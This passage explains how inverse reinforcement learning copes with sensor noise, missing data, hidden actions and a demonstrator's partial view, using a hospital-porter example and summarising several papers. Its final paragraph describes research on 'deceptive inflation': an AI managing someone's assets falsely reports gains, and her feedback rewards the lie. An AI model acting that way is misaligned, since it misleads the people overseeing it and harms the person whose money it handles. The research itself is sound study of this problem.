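AIRL suits larger problems because neural networks represent both the reward and the policy. Like GAIL, it trains a policy network alongside a second network that distinguishes the policy's behaviour from the expert's, but in AIRL the second network also learns a reward function. Noise can distort what that network learns. For example, if a faulty tracker shows the porter jumping between corridors, the network may learn to treat jumps as typical of him.

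In the master's thesis *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Noisy Observations*, Shrestha (2025) confirmed that noise harms AIRL, then combined AIRL with two existing techniques for learning hidden representations in sequential tasks. The combined method searches for the reward that makes the noisy observations most probable. In four standard simulated environments, it recovered the reward effectively but was less effective at reproducing the demonstrator's behaviour.

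A good reward doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because training the acting network on that reward can still fail. For a robot that will plan again in a different building, the reward may be more useful than the learned policy. Banerjee supervised the thesis, so it comes from the same circle of researchers as RIMEO.

### How much a wrong model of the demonstrator matters

A robot that ignores its tracker's errors has, in effect, a wrong model of the porter. Its model predicts that a porter with a weight of 1.95 will appear in the quiet corridor on 87.5% of trips, but the tracker records him there on only 80%. Theoretical results on misspecified models of people therefore also apply to unmodelled sensor errors.

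In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) first show that when actions are continuous, for any record and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but whose reward is far from the one the observer would infer. The recorded actions are also the ones he is most likely to take. The proof changes his behaviour only at exactly the recorded actions. For example, he might be extra likely to push the trolley with precisely the forces in the record, but not with forces a fraction higher or lower. Hong and colleagues think such a demonstrator is unlikely to exist.

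They then prove a more reassuring result. It requires the log-probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward weights, with curvature of at least c. This rules out, for example, an action that becomes less likely as a weight rises and later becomes more likely again. Under this condition,

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × D,

where θ* is the true reward, θ̃ is the inferred one, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrator's behaviour and the model's prediction. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

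With a tracker that is wrong 10% of the time, D is 0.022 in the corridor example. Between the two weights, the curvature is at least 0.109, so the bound allows an error of up to 0.64. The actual error, 1.95 minus 1.39, is 0.56. (A constant rate of sensor error breaks the concavity condition for the recorded behaviour, but in this simple case the concavity of the assumed model is enough.)

The result is less reassuring when the demonstrator is very consistent, because the curvature is then close to zero. Suppose the porter takes the quiet corridor on 99.9% of trips, which corresponds to a weight of 6.9, and the tracker is wrong only 1% of the time. The quiet corridor then appears in 98.9% of recorded trips, and the robot infers a weight of 4.5. The divergence is smaller than before, at 0.016, but the error in the weight is more than four times as large.

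In Hong and colleagues' experiments, small errors in the model of the demonstrator did not produce large errors in the inferred reward. They simulated people who were short-sighted, misunderstood how their actions worked or were still learning. They also collected demonstrations of a lunar-landing game from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The reward error fell as the assumed model moved closer to that policy. However, each task had only one unknown reward parameter, such as the position of the landing pad, so the weights of different features couldn't be traded off.

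A roughly correct model may be enough in practice. Chan, Critch and Dragan reported in *Human irrationality* (2021) that assuming the standard noisy model when the person had some other bias greatly harmed the inference. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength was often much better than using the standard model. The corridor example suggests the direction of the mistake matters. If the tracker's true error rate is 10% and the robot assumes 5%, it infers a weight of 1.61, which is closer to 1.95 than the weight it would infer by ignoring the errors. If it assumes 15%, it infers 2.56, which is further from 1.95 than if it ignored them.

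Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are much less optimistic, partly because they measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the distance between two sets of weights. Skalse and Abate object that this distance counts a harmless doubling of the weights as error and can be small even when the two sets rank policies in opposite orders. Their own measure removes differences that never affect the ranking of policies, scales both rewards to the same size, and then compares them. It is zero only if both rewards rank all policies identically.

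By this measure, weights of 1.39 and 1.95 do not differ at a single junction, because both favour the quiet corridor. Small sensor errors can matter when the demonstrator seems almost indifferent. If the porter takes the left of two corridors 51% of the time and the tracker misreads 3% of left turns as right turns but never the reverse, the record shows him going left on 49.5% of trips, and the inferred preference is the opposite of the true one. Skalse and Abate find that standard models of behaviour offer no guarantee against even arbitrarily small changes in the observed policy.

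Such a reversal would be harmless if the porter were nearly indifferent. But under the maximum-entropy model, a small weight can also mean that he has a strong preference and often acts carelessly. Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann that an observer can't learn both the reward and the model of behaviour from one set of data just by preferring the simplest combination. If the sensor errors are also unknown, the observer has to infer a third quantity from the same record.

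### Bounding the demonstrator's errors instead

An observer does not need a detailed model of a demonstrator's mistakes if it has a bound on how much value they lose overall. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) assume such a bound, ε_k, for each demonstrator k, with the loss measured against the best possible behaviour. For each demonstrator, the observer finds the set of rewards under which the loss is within the bound, then intersects these sets. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the intersection but cannot enlarge it.

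This approach can recover the right reward even when no demonstrator performs well, as long as they are good at different things. Kim and colleagues built a grid with 20 hidden shortcuts and gave each demonstrator knowledge of only one. As the number of demonstrators rose from one to 20, the loss of the truly best behaviour under the inferred reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With maximum-entropy IRL, the loss hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method assigns high reward to whatever the demonstrators do most often, and most of them miss any given shortcut.

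They also trained a language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who could each use only one of five tools correctly. On average, the trained model preferred the best answer to one with at most a single error in 70% of comparisons. A model trained with maximum-entropy IRL did so in 32%, which is worse than chance.

If the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose values and tightening them while checking performance. Their theory also requires that the bounds never exclude the true reward, and sensor errors can break this condition. Suppose the porter's weight is 1.95 and he really takes the crowded corridor on 12.5% of trips. His average loss is 0.24, within a declared bound of 0.25. But the tracker records him there on 20% of trips, so his apparent loss under the true reward is 0.39, and the robot rejects that reward and accepts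 no weight above 1.25. The bound therefore has to allow for the tracker's errors as well as the porter's.

### What calibration has to measure

The most direct way to settle the dispute is to check the tracker against the truth on some trips, for instance by having the porter scan a badge in each corridor. If the tracker is wrong on 10 of 100 checked trips, its true error rate is probably between 4% and 16%, which would put the porter's weight between 1.56 and 2.77. Checking about 860 trips would narrow these ranges to 8% to 12% for the error rate and 1.79 to 2.14 for the weight. More unchecked trips would not narrow them.

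The robot also needs a separate error rate for each corridor. Suppose the tracker misreads 10% of trips through the quiet corridor and 40% of trips through the crowded one, where people block its view. If the porter takes the quiet corridor 80% of the time, the two kinds of error cancel out, so the record also shows 80%. The robot would then infer the correct weight, 1.39, if it ignored the errors. If it applies the overall error rate of 16% to both corridors, it infers 2.77, twice the correct weight.

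A second sensor can replace the badge if its errors are independent of the first's. If two equally accurate trackers disagree on 18% of trips, each is wrong on either 10% or 90% of them, since 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and 90% is easy to rule out. But if the same crowd blocks both cameras, the trackers will tend to make the same mistakes and so disagree less often. The robot will then attribute errors that both trackers made to the porter.

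The hospital could also tell the porter which corridor to take for a week and see how often the tracker disagrees with the instructions. This calibrates the tracker without extra equipment, but if he sometimes forgets and takes his usual route, the robot will count those lapses as sensor errors.

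## What no method can recover from an incomplete record

Checking the tracker against badge scans helps because the scans are a new kind of evidence. Sometimes more tracker data can't help. A reward is identifiable from a given kind of record if an unlimited supply of such records would single it out. If two rewards give every possible record the same probability, no method can choose between them from those records alone.

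### What a perfect record leaves open

Even a perfect record of states and actions doesn't identify the reward. Rawat and Rust trace the problem to the first step of the inference. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the record reveals how often the demonstrator chooses each action, and these probabilities satisfy

log π(a|s) − log π(a′|s) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′),

where Q(s, a) is the value of action a, including everything that follows from it. The record therefore fixes only the differences between the values of actions in the same state.

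Suppose the hospital has ten junctions with three choices at each. The porter's choice probabilities contain 20 free numbers, because the three probabilities at each junction add up to one. If each choice has its own reward, there are 30 unknowns. Even if the robot knows the building and his discount factor, it has ten too few numbers to determine the rewards, one for each junction. These ten numbers are the cancelling bonuses from the first section.

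Rawat and Rust give an extreme example of a reward that always fits, in which each action's reward is the logarithm of its probability. A corridor the porter takes 88% of the time then has a reward of −0.13, and one he takes 12% of the time has a reward of −2.12. This reproduces his behaviour exactly, but it gives every junction the same value, as if he didn't care where he ended up. The robot can copy his habits with this reward but can't use it to work out a new route when a lift opens.

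Extra assumptions can supply the missing numbers. If the robot is given the reward of one action at each junction, for example that standing still has a reward of zero, it has ten more numbers and can calculate the rest. Economists call that action a normalising or anchor action. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serialised fiction by Lee, Sudhir and Wang. The study assumes that a reader who quits a story gets a reward of zero from then on. But a wrong anchor fits the record just as well as a right one, so the error appears only when the environment changes.

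Watching the same agent in a second environment can also help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021, according to Rawat and Rust, that this identifies the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in the two environments. The robot could watch the porter in weeks when the lift works and weeks when it doesn't. When the record is finite, the possible error depends on how different the two environments are.

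Most of the methods in earlier sections make another such assumption, that the reward is a weighted sum of features. This replaces the 30 unknown rewards with two weights, one for corridors and one for crowds. Even then, the choice between the long way and the short way isn't enough to separate the two weights.

### What missing data add

A gap in the record can leave further rewards that fit equally well. In the grip example, suppose the porter is slow with a share s of the boxes, whichever grip he uses. If g is the share he grips gently, the share of slow boxes is

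g·s + (1 − g)·s = s.

Since g cancels out, every share of gentle grips fits the record.

This ambiguity is more harmful than the one in a perfect record. With a perfect record, the possible rewards differ only by bonuses and lead to the same behaviour in the same building, so a robot that picks the wrong one will still do the porter's job there. With the incomplete record, gentle shares of 10% and 90% correspond to weights of −2.2 and 2.2. A robot that picks −2.2 when the correct weight is 2.2 will grip fragile boxes hard on its first day.

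If the two grips differ only slightly in timing, the reward is identifiable in principle but may take a very long time to learn. With the original timings, where 80% of gentle grips and 30% of firm ones are slow, the robot needs about 1,300 boxes to estimate a gentle share of 80% to within five percentage points. With 55% and 50% instead, it would need about 150,000. A small error in those percentages would also change the estimate much more.

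When the timings are identical, a pressure-sensing glove can measure the porter's grip on a hundred boxes. This gives a direct estimate of the share he handles gently, as long as wearing the glove doesn't change his grip.

### Actions that nobody recorded

So far the robot has known how often each grip is slow, because somebody measured it. Without those measurements, it has to infer the porter's choices and their effects together. Suppose he is slow with 70% of boxes. Several explanations would fit. He may grip 80% of the boxes gently, if gentle grips are slow 80% of the time and firm ones 30%, as before. He may grip about 71% gently, if the rates are 90% and 20%. Or he may use only one grip, which is slow 70% of the time.

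In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Felix Schur compares learning from a record with the actions missing to watching a video of a television whose channel keeps changing. Nobody can tell from the video whether the set is faulty or somebody off screen has a remote control. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, and viewers can affect the set only through the remote, the difference must come from their choices.

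Schur's method needs to know who produced each record. Write e for the demonstrator, o for the current observation and o′ for the next one. The probability of the next observation is a mixture over the hidden actions:

p(o′|o, e) = Σ_a p(o′|o, a) π_e(a|o)

The first factor is the effect of an action, which is the same for every demonstrator. The second is how often demonstrator e takes that action. Each new demonstrator adds a new mixture of the same effects.

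Many sets of effects can still produce these mixtures. Schur chooses the set that spans the smallest volume, so the actions differ from one another no more than the records require. With two grips and two speeds, this is the smallest difference in timing that can account for every porter. Suppose one porter is slow with 80% of boxes, a second with 30% and a third with 70%. Under this rule, one grip is slow 80% of the time and the other 30%, which implies that the third porter uses the slower grip on 80% of boxes.

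That answer is right if the first porter always grips gently and the second always grips firmly. If the most extreme porters are gentle only 80% and 20% of the time, they are slow with 70% and 40% of boxes. Applying the rule then means treating 70% and 40% as how often gentle and firm grips are slow, which makes the first porter appear to be always gentle. His inferred weight is therefore unbounded, although his true weight is 1.39.

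Schur proves that the method recovers the actions and their effects under several conditions:

- The observer knows how many actions there are, and has at least as many demonstrators as actions.
- A demonstrator's identity affects what happens next only through the action. A porter with a bad back who handles every box slowly would violate this condition.
- The actions have distinguishable effects. If two actions have the same effect, the method can at best recover how often a demonstrator takes one or the other.
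- The demonstrators' policies are "sufficiently scattered", which Schur describes as putting meaningfully different weights on the actions.

The last condition is stricter than that description suggests. It implies that every action in every state has at least one demonstrator who never takes it. With two actions, one demonstrator must always take the first and another must always take the second. The maximum-entropy model gives every action a positive probability, so demonstrators who follow it can't meet the condition exactly, but they can come close. If the two extreme porters are 99% consistent, the estimate for the third porter is 81% instead of 80%.

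Even when all the conditions hold, the robot recovers the actions without their names. It learns that there is a slower grip and a faster one, but not which is gentle. The names could also be swapped from one state to another. Schur proves that the naming is consistent everywhere if the possible observations form one connected space, the effects of actions vary continuously across it, and no two actions ever have the same effect. A small amount of labelled data is then enough to name the actions across the whole space. In a hospital with discrete junctions, the robot might need labels at each one.

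This result concerns only policies and dynamics. The robot still has to infer a reward from each policy, which is as ambiguous as it would be with a perfect record. It may also need a separate reward for each porter, because the method works only if the porters behave differently. The proofs assume that the observer knows the exact distribution of next observations. For finite data, Schur proposes fitting neural networks with a penalty on volume, but gives no experimental results in the main text.

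### Information that the demonstrator had and the record lacks

Sometimes the record contains every action but lacks a fact that influenced the expert's choices. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues give the example of doctors who choose Treatment A for patients with low blood pressure and Treatment B for everyone else. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the dataset doesn't include blood pressure.

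Suppose doctors give treatment B to three quarters of patients with identical records, and treatment A to the rest. Ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. But the data would be the same if they had chosen correctly every time, using a measurement that nobody recorded. In that case, a system that acts on the IRL result will give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

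Benac and colleagues assume that the doctors are near-optimal and ask how much missing information this assumption requires. Each recorded trajectory n has one latent factor, z_n, for everything missing from it, and this factor changes the trajectory's reward:

r_n(x, a) = r̄(x, a) + Σ_k κ(x, μ_k) z_{n,k,a}

Here x is the recorded part of the state, and r̄ is a reward shared by all trajectories. Each κ(x, μ_k) equals 1 at a centre μ_k and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The number z_{n,k,a} raises or lowers the reward for action a near that centre. The size of z_n is the sum of the absolute values of these numbers.

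The form of this equation makes the size of z_n meaningful. If z_n were multiplied by an adjustable weight, halving every z_n and doubling the weight would leave the behaviour unchanged. Fixing the height of the bumps prevents this. The scale also depends on how consistently the demonstrator is assumed to choose good actions, so Benac and colleagues keep that setting the same throughout.

Fitting takes two phases. The first runs ordinary IRL with every z_n set to zero, so that the shared reward accounts for as much of the behaviour as possible. The second freezes that reward and fits small factors that make the recorded actions near-optimal. Freezing the reward keeps the method from changing it to fit behaviour that should be attributed to missing information. The penalty counts each factor once per trajectory, so a fact that affects ten decisions is penalised no more than a fact that affects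 one.

Different facts can have the same effect on a decision, so the method doesn't try to reconstruct them. A doctor might choose A because the patient has low blood pressure or is allergic to B. In either case, z_n represents only a push towards A.

Benac and colleagues tested this on simulated navigation, simulated brain-tumour treatment, and records of how doctors treated low blood pressure in intensive care. In both simulations, they hid information that the experts had used. They also removed variables from the intensive-care records.

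| Task | Missing from the record | Actions matched by ordinary IRL | Actions matched with latent factors | Average size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | One fact that decides one turn | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation | One fact that decides two turns | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation | Two facts that decide one turn each | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Tumour treatment | One tissue measurement | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
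| Tumour treatment | Drug level and one tissue measurement | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
| Tumour treatment | Everything except time | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care | Nothing removed | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care | Everything except time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care | Everything except time | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden facts matter. Elsewhere, ordinary IRL was almost perfect.

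The sizes are more informative than the matching percentages. Each factor is fitted to the same actions it is used to explain, so a better match is expected, and factors fitted to past patients don't predict what a doctor will do for a new one. The size rose when the record lacked more of the information that decisions depended on, but stayed about the same when one hidden fact governed two turns instead of one. In intensive care, adding weakly predictive variables made almost no difference, so the size doesn't simply depend on how many variables are missing.

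The 5.63 for the full intensive-care dataset is harder to interpret, because no one knows what the doctors saw that wasn't recorded. If some of them made mistakes, the method would count the mistakes as missing information. Sizes from different tasks aren't comparable, since the variables and the number of bumps differ. Benac and colleagues add that the bumps become hard to fit when there are many variables.

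To choose between the two explanations of the doctors' behaviour, someone would have to recover the missing variable for at least some patients, for instance by looking up blood pressure in a sample of paper charts. If the doctors almost always gave A to patients with low readings, the doctors were consistent and the dataset was incomplete.

Economists usually make assumptions about the unseen influences instead. In the models that Rawat and Rust describe, these influences have a known distribution and, given the recorded state, are independent from one decision to the next. The researcher can then average over them. But if a nurse tells the porter at breakfast that X-ray is running late, the message may affect his choices all morning, which breaks the assumption of independence. Some methods allow for lasting influences, but Rawat and Rust say that these methods still require a lot of computation.

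### A demonstrator who sees imperfectly

In the last two cases the demonstrator knew more than the observer. He may also know less, as in the hospital where the robot saw crowds on camera that the porter couldn't see. The observer then needs a model of what the demonstrator believed.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, build this model from a partially observable MDP. After each action a, the demonstrator perceives z and updates his belief b, which gives a probability to every state s:

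b′(s′) = O(s′, a, z) Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(z|b, a)

The sum is the probability that the expert's action has taken him to s′, and O(s′, a, z) is the probability of perceiving z if he is now in s′. Dividing by P(z|b, a) makes the new probabilities add up to one. His policy maps beliefs to actions, and the observer looks for a reward that makes this policy optimal.

Suppose again that the short way is packed on half of all mornings, but the porter can now hear voices when he is at the first junction, on 90% of packed mornings and 20% of empty ones. Hearing them raises his probability that the short way is packed from 50% to 82%, and not hearing them lowers it to 11%. With his usual weights, he takes the short way on 22% of mornings with voices and 83% of mornings without.

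A robot can recover the crowd weight of −2 if its data include what he heard. From the camera footage alone, it sees him take the short way on 28% of packed mornings and, if it fixes the corridor weight at −1, infers a crowd weight of about −1.5.

Choi and Kim consider an observer that has either the demonstrator's complete policy or, in the case they call more practical, a record of his actions and perceptions. The record of perceptions is the second item on Russell's original list, and a robot that follows the porter with a camera usually won't have it. If the robot knows how well sound carries in the hospital, it can average over what he might have heard, but it then faces the problems of hidden data again.

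Much of the difficulty of planning comes from the number of possible histories. With three actions and two perceptions at each step, a demonstrator could have any of about 60 million histories after ten steps. A belief condenses the history into one probability per state, but beliefs vary continuously, so planning with them is still hard. Choi and Kim also use finite-state controllers, small diagrams in which each node specifies an action and each perception leads to another node. A controller can represent a policy with limited memory without tracking beliefs.

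*Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023) extends maximum causal entropy IRL to this setting. It replaces the recorded features at each step with their average over the belief, Σ_s b(s) f(s, a), and matches the expected features to these averages. Planning is the hard part, because a learner with limited sight must choose the same way in all states that look alike to it, which makes the problem non-convex.

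Their planner replaces the hard problem with a linear approximation around the current policy and takes a limited step towards the approximation's solution. It then calculates how often the new policy would visit each state. If the new policy is no better than the old one, the planner rejects it and tries a smaller step. The resulting policy is only locally optimal, but the planner found one for a problem with 36,361 states within the one-hour limit, and none of the other solvers tested could. The planner already had the reward in these tests, so they show that planning scales. Inference on large problems requires this, but it doesn't guarantee that inference will work.

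Djeumou and colleagues also tested learning from an expert that sees more than the learner. In a small maze, the learner could see only the walls next to it. When the expert could see everything, the learned policy's reward was 57% lower without memory and 18% lower with some memory than when the expert's view was also limited. The expert knew which passage to take, but the learner couldn't distinguish passages that looked alike.

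Giving the learner a rule about the task, such as avoiding the traps with at least 90% probability, reduced this loss. With the rule, the learner did almost as well whichever expert it learned from. In a simulated village, a wheeled robot learned from ten drives by a person who often crossed gravel, although the reward used for scoring penalised gravel heavily. The robot also drove on gravel unless it was given a rule to avoid gravel on the way to the goal.

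Such rules are useful when the designer knows they are true, but they add information that the demonstrations don't contain. The village test shows that the robot can follow a rule about gravel, not that it can infer the driver's dislike of gravel from imperfect driving. The method also assumes that the observer knows how actions change the state and how reliable each perception is.

### Beliefs against preferences

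If the observer doesn't know what the demonstrator believes, it may be unable to separate his beliefs from his preferences. Suppose the porter always gives the same probability b to the short way being packed, and his crowd weight is w. He expects 2b crowded corridors there, so the log-odds of his taking the short way are 2 + 2bw. If he takes it on 12 trips in 100, the log-odds are about −2, so

b·w = −2.

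He may be certain of a crowd and have a weight of −2, think a crowd is 50% likely and have a weight of −4, or think it 20% likely and have a weight of −10. The product of probability and weight is −2 in each case, and observing more trips would only confirm that product.

The difference matters if the hospital puts up screens showing how crowded each corridor is. On packed mornings, a porter with a weight of −2 would still take the short way on 12% of trips, while a porter with a weight of −4 would take it on about one trip in 400.

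Rawat and Rust describe the usual assumption in economics, rational expectations, which is that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. A researcher can then estimate the beliefs from data on what happened. If the short way is packed on half of all mornings, b is 0.5 and w is −4. Rawat and Rust call rational expectations a strong assumption. They add that IRL methods that learn directly from recorded transitions rely on it implicitly, although they seem to require fewer assumptions because they don't need a model of the environment.

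In some tasks the researcher already knows the reward. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong of how professional tennis players choose where to serve. A server wants to win the game, so Anderson and colleagues set the reward at 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the players' choices then reveal how they think each serve affects their chances of winning. Anderson and colleagues argue that distorted beliefs explain why the players serve less well than they could.

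That inference would be much weaker for a porter, who may care about crowds, distance, noise and the people he meets. Rawat and Rust add that there is relatively little work on whether poor choices come from wrong beliefs or from an inability to find the best action. In the hospital, the screens would help, because once the porter can see that the short way is packed, b is 1 and the robot can infer w from his choices. It can then use w to work out what he believed on the mornings before the screens went up, but only if his dislike of crowds hasn't changed since.

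People who judge AI systems may also see only part of what happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), Lang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning from human feedback can then lead to "deceptive inflation", in which a system makes its performance look better than it is. In one of their examples, an AI manages somebody's assets and assures her that they are growing when they aren't. If she sees only its reports, she will prefer a false report of a gain to an honest report of a loss, and she can't tell the false report from a true one. Her feedback therefore rewards the outcome she believes happened, and comparing more reports won't correct this. Modelling her beliefs would help explain why she preferred a report, but somebody would have to check the account to find out whether the gain was real.
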